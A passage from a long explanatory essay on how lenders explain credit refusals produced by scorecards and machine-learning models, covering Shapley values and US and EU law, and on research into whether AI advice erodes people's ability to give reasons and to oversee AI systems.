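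| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 68 | 8 | 90 | 30 |
| Use of available credit | 30 | 52 | 22 | 54 | 24 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 48 | 3 | 70 | 25 |
| Recent enquiries | 40 | 36 | None (4 above) | 44 | 4 |
| Total | 175 | 204 | 29 | 258 | 83 |

His main problem is using too much of his available credit under the first method, but it is his payment history under the second, which ranks his use of credit third. Both notices would be lawful, and the commentary doesn't require the lender to say which comparison it made. It also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results to either one.

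Nobody could see what led to the loan officer's decision, but anyone can see how this model reaches one, because the whole decision consists of four numbers and a pass mark. All four numbers went into the total, though, and picking out a "principal" one requires a comparison that isn't part of the formula, so the matching test can have more than one right answer even for a completely transparent model.

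The applicant can't learn from either notice how to pass next time. He needs 25 more points. If he raised his points for credit use to the average for people who just passed, he would have 197 and the lender would refuse him again. Raising his points for payment history to the average for all applicants would give him 205, but a record of late payments takes years to mend, while he can pay down a credit card this month.

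### Shapley values

A scorecard's total is easy to break down by factor because the points for each factor don't depend on the others. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor usually depends on the rest of the file, so there are no separate points to compare. A common solution is to use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. In 2017 the computer scientists Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them into a popular tool for explaining a model's predictions.

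The lender chooses a reference applicant, such as the average person who barely passed. It then changes the reference applicant into the real one, one factor at a time, and records how much the score changes each time. A factor's effect can depend on which others have already been changed, so the lender repeats this in every possible order and averages the results for each factor. That average is the factor's Shapley value, and the values for all the factors add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores.

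The order makes no difference on the scorecard. If the reference applicant is the average person who just passed, the Shapley values equal the shortfalls in the table, with use of credit first at 22 points, so in that sense they extend the older method.

Now suppose the decorator's bank has a cut-off of 640, and its model gives these scores:

| | Low card balances | High card balances |
|---|---|---|
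| Steady income | 700 | 680 |
| Irregular income | 690 | 540 |

The decorator has both problems, and the reference applicant has neither. If we change income first, the score drops 10 points, and changing the card balances then lowers it by another 150. If we change the balances first, the score drops 20 points, and changing income then lowers it by another 140. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 75 points for income and 85 for card balances, which add up to the full drop of 160. His notice would list card balances first and irregular income second.

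The model deducts few points for either problem alone, so he would score 690 if he paid off his cards, though he might reasonably conclude that each one lowered his score a lot and that he has to fix both. Another bank's model might always deduct 75 points for irregular income and 85 for high balances. It would give him the same score, Shapley values and notice, but paying off his cards would raise his score there only to 625, and that bank would refuse him again.

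Shapley values can also mislead because they depend on the reference applicant, just as the scorecard's reasons did. And they can rank a reason too low if the model records it twice. Suppose late payments lower someone's score by a total of 60 points, but the model counts them over both the past year and the past two years. Each entry might get 30 points, and card balances, which lower the score by 40 points, would then rank first. A lender can prevent this by adding up the points for related factors before ranking them.

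Changing factors one at a time can also create impossible borrowers, such as one with no credit cards who owes $9,000 on them. The model's score for such a borrower means very little, but it still goes into the average. Twenty factors can be changed in more than two quintillion different orders, so software often takes shortcuts or works from a sample.

It isn't obvious how a regulator would decide whether Shapley values are close enough to the two methods in the commentary. Those methods compare an applicant's score on each factor, and a machine-learning model may not have such scores.

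### What US law requires now

The bureau used to offer lenders more guidance on this. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders who based credit decisions on complex algorithms still owed specific reasons, even if their model was too opaque for them to work the reasons out. A second circular, 2023-03, warned lenders not to just tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form. For example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender had cut someone's credit because of particular things he bought.

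The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's statement that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final".

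Withdrawing the circulars didn't change the rule they interpreted. A lender with an opaque model still has to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors the model scored, and it is hard to read the rule as exempting complex models. The withdrawal probably matters more for enforcement, since lenders now have less reason to expect the bureau to enforce the requirement.

The bureau changed Regulation B itself in 2026, after proposing the changes in November 2025. The CFPB's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, describes two new rules, neither of which removes an applicant's right to reasons. The April rule ended liability under the regulation for practices that have a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory intent. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that it took effect on 21 July and that a court challenge in Washington won't be fully briefed until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration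 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit in October.

This rule could make a refusal notice less useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Under the amended regulation, they have to show that the lender intended to discriminate, and they can't learn anyone's intentions from a list of factors computed from a model.

The May rule dropped denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small business loans. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, it also raised the reporting threshold from 100 such loans a year to 1,000. The decorator can still get the reasons for his own refusal, but regulators can't use this data to compare them with the reasons given to thousands of other small businesses.

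The campaign group Better Markets has complained that a US federal bank regulator's AI framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). By contrast, from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and to let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The law would help an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payments, but it would not help an applicant with correct data find out why it counted against him.

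### Two European rulings

The Court of Justice of the EU has developed rights to an explanation from data protection law, separately from the EU AI Act's rules on credit scoring. Its 2023 SCHUFA ruling concerned a woman whose bank had refused her a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but not how much weight it gave each factor. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

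The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the loan applicant couldn't have got an explanation from either company, because the credit agency hadn't made the decision and the bank couldn't explain the score. SCHUFA had argued that the lender makes the decision, and Workday makes much the same argument about its own clients.

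The court's test is how much the score influences the lender, so a bank can't safely avoid it by having an officer click "accept" on every file. If she follows the score almost every time, it is hard to say that she made the decision. To show that she did, the bank would want evidence that she gave different answers to people with the same score and could explain why.

In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit company claimed that some of this information was a trade secret, it would have to show that information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the competing interests.

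The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The decorator's bank could do this by writing "With low card balances, you would have scored 690". The list of Shapley values didn't give him this information, and the bank can compute it just as easily.

### What is left for the loan officer to explain

If the model makes the whole decision, the officer has little to explain. When the decorator asks about his savings, she can truthfully say that the model doesn't count them. That may annoy him, but it is more candid than a made-up reason, and he could use it to look for a lender that does count savings.

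If a loan officer is allowed to approve an applicant despite his score, the computed reasons explain only the score. When she turns him down, she also has to explain why she didn't override it and what she made of any information the model didn't include. This is a smaller task than assessing the whole file, but in some ways harder, because she can't get the answer from the model.

A bank might ask whether a human underwriter's contribution is worth having. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment on car loans, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones, where one might hope human reasons would help most. The gap was also wider where underwriters' incentives were more likely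 to conflict with the lender's, so poor judgment may not explain all of it.

But that experiment compared people with a machine. There is good evidence that seeing a score can improve people's own judgment.

### Loan committees that expected a score

In *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2015), Paravisini and Schoar tested a credit score at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to businesses without audited accounts. Its loan officers collect the figures themselves, for example by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. The loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then discuss each application as a committee. If they can't decide, they refer it to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information.

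For four months in eight branches, a research assistant in the room randomly assigned each application to one of three conditions. The committee saw no score, saw the score at the start, or made a provisional decision knowing that it would see the score afterward. The score used only information that the committee already had.

Without a score, committees failed to decide on 11% of applications. Scores cut this by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%. They also raised the average time committees spent on each application by about 46 seconds, from under five minutes, and most of the extra time went on the slower cases. Here the advice made people think for longer, unlike much of the advice in earlier sections.

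About three-quarters of the increase in decisions came from provisional decisions, which committees made before seeing the score and almost never changed afterwards. Knowing that a score was coming seems to have made people use what they already knew. Paravisini and Schoar couldn't establish why. Committee members may have worked harder because a careless decision would be obvious once the score was revealed, which would suggest that their reasons improved. Or they may have felt safer deciding because they could point to the score if the loan went bad.

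There is some evidence that the decisions didn't get worse. Default rates in the pilot branches fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to similar branches, from a base of 9.5%, though the drop was only borderline statistically significant.

By the third month, committees reached a decision as often on applications without a score as on those with one. Paravisini and Schoar think the committees had learned to infer the score from the file. This is a little like a test of unaided performance, and it suggests learning rather than deskilling. But it doesn't show whether committees could defend their decisions, and they were still seeing scores on other files. They also approved nearly everyone and mostly argued about how much to lend, so they rarely had a refusal to explain.

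### What officers know that the model doesn't

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied the reverse question of whether human discretion improves a model's advice. They worked with a platform that uses a neural network to score business customers and recommend how much credit suppliers should give them. A randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers got a slider to adjust the recommended credit line based on their own expertise and private information.

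Suppliers with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers. Credit risk improved only among very obscure private firms, with no public accounts and no social media, and the slider made no detectable difference to risk for other firms. Where suppliers were competing hard for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but won more sales. The study shows where a person is likely to improve on the model's recommendations, but it doesn't show that the advice improved anyone's judgment, because everyone in the study had it.

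A slider records how far someone disagreed with the model but not why. A supplier who raised a customer's credit limit because she had visited its warehouse would leave the same record as one who raised it to take business from a rival. The first supplier's reason concerns the customer's ability to pay, while the second's is a commercial reason that the model was not built to consider.

Written comments can separate the two. For *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had access to such comments from a Chinese small-business lender. Its AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and files a report. The company had previously let the AI decide alone, but brought people back because the AI was rejecting too many applicants after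 regulators capped interest rates.

The researchers analysed about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024, 61% of which the AI had recommended refusing. They estimated how much profit each loan would have made on the AI's terms and compared this with what it actually made. The officers' decisions made slightly more than the AI's would have on 52% of the loans, but slightly less on average, because some of them lost a lot of money.

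Officers did better when their comments were longer or contained information the AI was unlikely to have, such as a son's willingness to share the interest payments or the story behind a lawsuit. The difference was roughly 0.2% to 0.9% of the amount lent, depending on the measure. It was larger when officers had overridden a recommendation to refuse the loan.

This is rare evidence that stated reasons are associated with better decisions. If officers had written the comments only to justify approvals they had already decided on, longer comments would have no obvious connection with profit. But the researchers didn't vary what officers wrote, and an officer may find more to say about a good borrower. The estimates also depend on guesses about what would have happened on the AI's terms. The data cover only approved loans, so they don't show how well officers explained refusals, for which US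 law gives applicants the right to a reason.

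## Practices meant to keep people able to explain themselves

The Chinese loan officers who wrote longer comments made better loans, though nobody knows whether the writing helped. A bank that thinks it did could make its officers write down their reasons before they see the software's recommendation. It could also question those reasons while they decide, make them answer to someone for the decision afterwards, or have them assess some applications without the software. Researchers have mostly tested such practices by counting errors, but preventing errors doesn't necessarily make people better at explaining their decisions. Some practices improve the bank's records but do little for the officers who write them.

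### Writing down a view first

Suppose the officer has to record her decision and her reasons before she sees the decorator's score of 540. Her entry shows what she can decide and justify without the AI. If she then changes her mind, the file keeps both versions, and an auditor can see which reasons she added after the score appeared.

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tried something similar with 21 people, most of whom had investing experience. Participants chose funds for an imaginary cautious investor, using two AI assistants in turn. One recommended funds to buy or sell at the press of a button. The other required people to type out a plan and their reasons, then returned the text with comments inserted in bold. For example, when a participant planned to buy one of two biotechnology funds, the assistant commented that the two had different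 focuses, so holding both would spread the risk.

People spent an average of 17.5 minutes with the second assistant and 8.6 with the first, and most of the extra time went on writing. Eleven people preferred the recommendations and ten preferred the comments. After using the recommendations, 86% felt confident in their decisions, but only 43% were satisfied once they saw how their funds had done. With the comments, 67% felt confident and 67% were satisfied. Reicherts and colleagues think people who had written out their reasons understood the risks better, but the evidence is weak because the study had only 21 participants and used invented fund prices.

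People who had worked out their plans thoroughly said they got little from the comments. One admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". Reicherts and colleagues didn't grade the written reasons, so we don't know whether the comments improved them. A bank that used such an assistant would need to keep each officer's original text, because the version with comments mixes the officer's reasons with the AI's.

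Another option is to show the AI's answer only when the person disagrees with it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Their mistakes broke down like this:

| Share of all decisions | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
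|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct answer from the AI | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong answer from the AI | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so never saw its answer | Not applicable | 1.9% |
| All mistakes | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in total mistakes could be due to chance. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice makes people accept less wrong advice but neglect more correct advice. The table doesn't support the second part. People agreed with the AI less often when its answer appeared only after a disagreement, but they had already disagreed with it in all of those cases. A separate experiment, in which 80 people could call up the AI's answer whenever they wanted, supports the conclusion better. They called it up for 27% of the pairs. When the AI was right, they did worse than with its answer always on the screen, because they often hadn't looked.

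A bank officer who makes the same mistake as the software would get no prompt to reconsider. If her bank also asked for reasons only when she overrode a recommendation, she wouldn't have to explain her decision either.

Deciding before seeing the AI's analysis can also make decisions worse, as it did for the doctors in Everett's trial who wrote their own analysis first.

Writing reasons before seeing the score is probably more likely to preserve the ability to give them than writing a note afterward, because the officer has to reason through each file herself. But these experiments didn't measure whether people's ability changed over time. An officer with sixty files to review could also type "looks risky" just to make the score appear.

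### Questioning the grounds during the decision

Software could respond to a vague reason such as "looks risky" by asking what makes it risky. For *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) built a system that examines a person's reasons without revealing its own answer. Their 402 participants predicted whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, selected the facts they had relied on, and rated their confidence.

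Suppose someone predicts a high price because a house is large and in good condition. The system uses a statistical model of house prices to estimate the chance of a high price from those two facts alone, which might be 67%. It then adds the facts the person left out, one at a time. If adding the three bedrooms raises the estimate by 11 percentage points, the system asks how much the bedrooms would change the person's confidence. It shows its estimate, along with a comparison from past sales, only after the person answers. It also checks for facts the person cited that count against the prediction, and for facts that support a different prediction.

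A bank's version could prompt the loan officer to explain how the decorator's savings affect her decision, which he is likely to ask her himself, but only if its model included savings. Grace's hiring software couldn't have prompted her about Leila's interview because its model didn't include interviews.

Tian and colleagues compared this system with ordinary recommendations with explanations. When the model was wrong, people gave the same wrong answer 54% of the time after questioning and 67% of the time after a recommendation. When the model was right, they did not give its answer 28% of the time after questioning and 20% of the time after a recommendation.

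The model was right about eight houses out of ten. Over ten houses, questioning therefore prevented at most 0.25 mistakes and caused about 0.6. If those rates stayed the same, the model would have to be wrong nearly 40% of the time for questioning to prevent as many mistakes as it caused. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

All the participants recorded a prediction and the facts behind it before they got any help. When the model was wrong, people who received its recommendations still ended up with the same wrong answer two times out of three, although some would have made the same mistakes alone. So committing to an answer first doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice.

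Participants found the questioning more mentally demanding, and 75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer would have preferred a direct recommendation. The questioning reduced shared mistakes mainly among people who knew the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. That is mildly encouraging for professionals, who know their own field well.

Tian and colleagues also had people predict the prices of five houses without help, before and after using the AI. They found no significant difference in learning between the kinds of assistance. People whose reasons the system had questioned also didn't rate themselves as better at explaining their predictions. A test with one session and five houses could easily miss a small benefit, but so far there is no evidence that being questioned by software teaches people to question themselves.

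### Training and a second person

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes takes much less time than questioning every decision. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students did a simplified flying task with an automated aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Yet in the six cases where the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges, they followed the aid an average of 3.9 times. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it. However, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 89 compared with 84.

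Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training specifically on automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions but did not reduce the number of events they missed. Working in pairs helped with neither problem.

Requiring a second signature on every refusal may not help a bank's officers explain their decisions, since both officers can rely on the same score. Neither a signature nor a training course makes anyone give a reason. For instance, classes changed what Pakistani judges asked their chatbot to do, but nobody tested whether they could defend their rulings any better.

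### Having to answer to someone

A second officer could be more useful if her job were to ask the first officer's reasons for refusing the loan. Whether this improves the first officer's thinking depends on when the second officer asks and what the first officer knows about the second's beliefs.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people about four controversial policies, including the death penalty. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant whose views they knew to be liberal, knew to be conservative, or didn't know. Everyone wrote down their thoughts on each issue, either before or after taking a position.

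The researchers scored those thoughts for complexity. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone who saw why victims and criminals would disagree, and supported execution only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain, scored 5.

The results supported three predictions. People who knew their listener's politics shifted towards the listener's views. Those who didn't know, and hadn't yet taken a position, thought in more complex and self-critical ways. People who had already committed to a position mostly looked for reasons why they were right, which Tetlock and colleagues call defensive bolstering.

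This is a problem for recording a decision first. An officer who has entered "refuse" is at least slightly committed, so having to justify herself may only make her look for more reasons to refuse. Telling her in advance that she will have to justify her decision may not prevent this, since the participants who took a position first also knew they would have to justify it.

A better form might have her list the points for and against the decorator, including both the irregular income and the eight months of savings, before she can enter a decision. The grid in Goh's trial works a bit like this. But Tetlock's participants had no AI, so the benefit of thinking first might disappear once people see a confident AI recommendation.

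*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarises a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. The review found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. Wilkins points out that people at work often know who their audience is.

A loan officer whose manager is proud of the new software can guess which decision will cause her the least trouble. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that accountability can lead them to emphasise information that is acceptable to the people they answer to, even if it isn't the most accurate. Such changes may also be temporary. Government Executive (2017) describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's opinion and return to their own when the audience is gone. An officer who cites irregular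 income only because her manager likes to see it produces a tidier file without getting better at giving reasons.

Several experiments have tested whether accountability makes people use machines more carefully. Wilkins cites one from 2000, also by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which accountability reduced both missed events and wrongly followed instructions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less accurate aid, unless they were accountable for their performance.

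The results for pilots were less encouraging. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable in the experiment had no significant effect on their performance. Only the pilots who said they felt accountable did better. Professionals already answer to someone, so telling them they are accountable may add little. The pilots who felt accountable may also have been more conscientious to begin with.

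These experiments counted errors and didn't assess anyone's explanations. Wilkins did ask 40 people how prepared they felt to justify the decisions they made in a simulation with an automated partner, but didn't test whether they could. Half of them expected an interview afterwards. That half behaved differently from the others but didn't feel significantly better prepared.

The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* describes a theoretical model that Dirk Lindebaum and his colleagues published in the *Academy of Management Review* in 2026. They propose that managers lose skills when they use AI as a shortcut under time pressure, but can gain skills if they use it to test their own reasoning, especially when they know they will have to justify their decisions. Lindebaum argues that unexplained AI output can even help, because managers have to work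 out the explanation themselves.

The lung cancer radiologists fit this theory well, since they worked out for themselves whether their tool's results made sense, but their colleagues in two other departments didn't. A chatbot usually gives a fluent explanation, so a manager may not notice anything missing. The theory also needs evidence on what happens when people face time pressure and accountability at once, as the judges in Shenzhen do.

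### Regular work without the AI

If people lose an ability because they stop using it, the obvious remedy is to make them use it. The bank could switch off its software for one file in 20. If officers make the right decision 85% of the time with the software and 75% without it, the bank would make, on average, one extra mistake for every 200 files.

The lender could avoid most of those mistakes by showing the officer the recommendation after she has decided but before the applicant hears anything. It could also have her practise on old files where it knows whether the borrower repaid. That would show her when her reasons had led to a bad decision, but it wouldn't work for refused applicants, because they never received a loan to repay.

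The colonoscopy studies don't show whether regularly doing some work without AI is enough to preserve doctors' skills. Doctors in both the Polish and Japanese studies did this, and unaided detection fell in Poland, possibly for other reasons, but not in Japan. Neither study compared these doctors with others who always used AI, which would have shown whether the breaks helped.

An officer who works without software and only clicks "approve" or "refuse" practises making decisions but not explaining them. If the bank wants her to stay able to explain her decisions, she has to write down her reasons on those files, and somebody has to read them. Her written reasons would also give the bank a regular measure of her unaided performance, which it can't get from notes she writes with the software on. She might still paste the file into a chatbot on her phone, in which case her reasons wouldn't show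 how she performs unaided.

### Defending a decision aloud

Officers find it harder to pass off the AI's reasons as their own in a live conversation. A manager could pick two of an officer's files at random each month and spend 15 minutes asking about each, for example why the decorator's savings weren't enough. This would take each of them half an hour a month, far less than writing a note on every file.

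Research on accountability suggests that the officer should know, before she makes a decision, that any file might be selected, including those where she agreed with the software. It also suggests that the manager should withhold his opinion until she has answered. If she handles 200 files a month, however, each has only a 1% chance of selection, which may be too low to affect how she treats an ordinary file. The bank could question trainees more often, since they may never have learned to explain a decision without the software.

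Doing well in such a conversation wouldn't prove that the officer decided for the reasons she gave, because an articulate person could invent a good defence on the spot. The manager can make this harder by asking about facts that the software's explanation left out. To answer, the officer would need to know the file, whatever had led to her decision.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a milder version of this idea. Its committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* describes a requirement that authors submit a video explaining their work. Having to explain a proof on camera gives someone a good reason to understand it first. But they can rehearse or read a script that a language model wrote, and viewers can't interrupt to ask why a step holds.

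A few minutes of live questions would be a much better test, but the conference would need enough questioners who understand the proofs. The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale. A manager who has read only the software's summary of the file won't know to ask about the decorator's savings.

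## What weaker human reason-giving would mean for oversight of AI

A manager who has read only the software's summary is supposed to supervise both the loan officer and the software, and he is in a poor position to correct either. Human oversight means arrangements in which people can understand, question, correct or stop an AI system. Many laws depend on it for high-stakes decisions. If AI advice weakens people's ability to give reasons, oversight could fail even while the same people keep approving the same files. The argument for this has four steps:

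1. To oversee an AI system, people must be able to say why one of its outputs is wrong.
2. They keep that ability by practising giving reasons.
3. AI advice leaves them with less practice.
4. Over the years, therefore, oversight turns into rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations without examining their grounds.

### Saying why an output is wrong

An overseer can sometimes stop a system without explaining what is wrong with it. For example, an officer who notices that the software has refused forty applicants in a row can switch it off and let someone else find the fault.

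Correcting a system takes more than a sense that one of its outputs is wrong. Suppose the officer thinks the decorator's score of 540 is too low. If she can say only that he seems like a safe bet, the bank can at most change its decision on his file. But if she can explain that the model ignores savings, the bank can look for other applicants affected by the same problem. Her objection is useful because it applies beyond one case, as any reason does on Schauer's account.

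Finding fault with an AI's reasons may also be easier than producing good ones. If Mercier and Sperber are right that people are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own, an officer who has become bad at writing refusals might still spot a bad one. But written rationales swayed the MIT Solve screeners on subjective criteria, so a bank shouldn't count on its officers to catch bad reasons.

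The evidence on practice is thin, because the colonoscopy studies disagree and none of them tested explanations. AI advice doesn't always reduce practice, since the Colombian loan committees spent longer on applications when they had a score. An officer who signs drafted refusals all day surely gets less practice than one who writes them, but nobody knows how much practice she needs.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) models this, based on work by Singh and colleagues. In the model, people gain skill by working through cases that the AI gets wrong, and lose it by leaving cases to the AI. To maintain their skill, they must work through a share γ / (φπ + γ) of all cases themselves, where π is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, φ is the rate at which people learn from those cases, and γ is the rate at which skill fades.

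The table below assumes that φ is ten times γ. In the middle column, people learn only from the AI's failures. In the last column, they also learn from cases the AI gets right, but half as much per case.

| Cases the AI gets wrong | Cases people must work through, learning only from failures | Cases people must work through, also learning from the AI's successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 15% |
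| 5% | 67% | 16% |
| 1% | 91% | 17% |

In the middle column, the better the AI is, the more of the work people have to do themselves. In the paper's example, a radiology department would have to make its radiologists read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI, so the hospital might question whether the software was worth buying.

This paradox holds as long as people learn even slightly less from the AI's successes than from its failures, but the last column shows how small the effect can become. That column is probably more realistic for this skill, because an officer who works through an ordinary file and writes down her reasons practises giving them whether or not the software would have agreed with her. The rates in the table are invented, though, and a bank would have to measure its own.

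### Why people with the skill may stop checking

People can also start approving AI outputs without properly checking them, even if they haven't lost any skill. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises research by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI rarely fails, a person checking it spends nearly all her effort on outputs that were already right, so an organisation has to pay more and more to keep her vigilant.

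*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of getting any effort from people grows without limit as the AI improves.

Suppose a proper check takes the officer $5 worth of effort and gives her an 80% chance of catching a mistake. The bank can't see whether she checks, so it pays her a bonus for each file that turns out to be right. Each mistake costs the bank $2,000.

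| Files the AI gets wrong | What a check saves the bank, on average | Bonus per correct file needed to make checking worthwhile for her |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $160 | $62.50 |
| 1% | $16 | $625 |
| 0.1% | $1.60 | $6,250 |

When the AI gets 1% of files wrong, a check is worth more than three times the $5 of effort it takes, but the bank would have to pay a bonus of $625 on almost every file to get it done. At 0.1%, a check is worth less than the effort, so the bank would do better to trust the software and accept an occasional mistake. Bastani and Cachon write that a rational organisation might do this, limit its use of AI, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

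The table leaves out that real officers get salaries and often care about doing their jobs well. The bank could also pay for something other than accuracy, for example by planting a known mistake in one file out of 20 and paying the officer $125 for each one she catches. That would cost about $5 a file however good the AI became, though the bank would also need a penalty for false alarms. If she had to say what was wrong with each planted file, she would also get some practice at giving reasons.

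The bank could also use planted mistakes to find out why an officer had stopped catching errors. If she catches them once the bank pays her to, she had the skill but no motive to use it, as seems partly true of the people in the film experiments. If she still misses them, she needs training or a different job.

### Whether there was good oversight to lose

The argument depends on the assumption that people used to oversee algorithms reasonably well, which Green (2022) doubts in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

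Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "accept". People with real discretion often reject good advice and follow bad advice. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Green also cites a more encouraging evaluation, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

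His second objection is that these policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

This partly weakens the four-step argument, because if overseers were already poor at catching errors, a further decline in their reasoning would do less harm than the argument suggests. But Green's evidence is about whether people override algorithms at the right times, not whether they can explain why. An officer who often misses errors can still usefully tell the bank about the ones she catches.

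### When AI writes the records

Banks, hospitals and courts use written reasons to check that their staff are thinking, which becomes harder once AI writes those reasons. The problem can also reinforce itself, because auditors learn what good decisions look like from past records, and companies may train new AI systems on those same records.

Suppose officers who write their own notes mention savings in 30% of files. The bank then buys drafting software that mentions only the factors in its credit model, which leaves savings out. Once the software writes 80% of the notes, savings appear in 6% of files. An auditor might conclude that savings rarely matter. If the next version of the software is trained on these notes, it will mention savings in about 6% of its drafts.

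The damage isn't necessarily permanent. If officers still write a fifth of the notes themselves, savings will appear in about 11 of every 100 files after the next version and 15 after the one after that, because each version learns partly from the officers. But if officers stop writing notes or start to imitate the drafts, savings won't return to the record.

Records of decisions have a similar weakness. If officers accept 99 out of 100 of the software's recommendations without examining them, an auditor who compares their decisions with the software's will find 99% agreement. This agreement adds little evidence that the software is right, because most of the officers' decisions are copies of its recommendations. Training a new model to predict what officers approve would make the same mistake of treating those decisions as independent judgments.

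*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) uses the term "capacity dissolution" for what happens when an institution keeps producing its usual outputs while the ability to explain, contest or repair them fades. Schools have long treated an essay as evidence of understanding, and employers have treated a case note as evidence of judgment, but people can use AI to produce both without understanding the subject or exercising judgment. The change can look like improvement at first, because reports get cleaner and arrive faster. The loss appears later, for example when a caseworker can't explain why someone was ineligible for a benefit.

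Yao's argument is conceptual, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The card-trick experiment suggests that human records were never entirely reliable. Still, a bank can reduce the problem fairly cheaply by recording which words came from the software and keeping a set of notes that officers wrote without it.

The sociologist Max Weber described modern history as a "disenchantment" in which people could explain more and more of the world, and government agencies that gave reasons were part of it. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi fear that this could reverse if agencies rely on predictions that nobody can explain. They accept that greater efficiency can outweigh this loss in particular cases, but think that many such cases together could change how people understand the state.

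They wrote about algorithms that give no intelligible reasons, whereas a language model gives many. A government that used one to draft every decision letter might seem easier to understand than before. But if the letters didn't describe what led to the decisions, and no official could defend them, people would understand their government less than they thought they did.

### Why the public may not object

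Public anger might force institutions to take oversight seriously, but only if people can tell real oversight from oversight in name only. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. A human made some of the decisions, an algorithm made others, and a human made the rest after reviewing an algorithm's recommendation.

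People generally see machine judgments as less fair than human ones. Adding a human reviewer, even one who did very little, closed this gap among white and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate.

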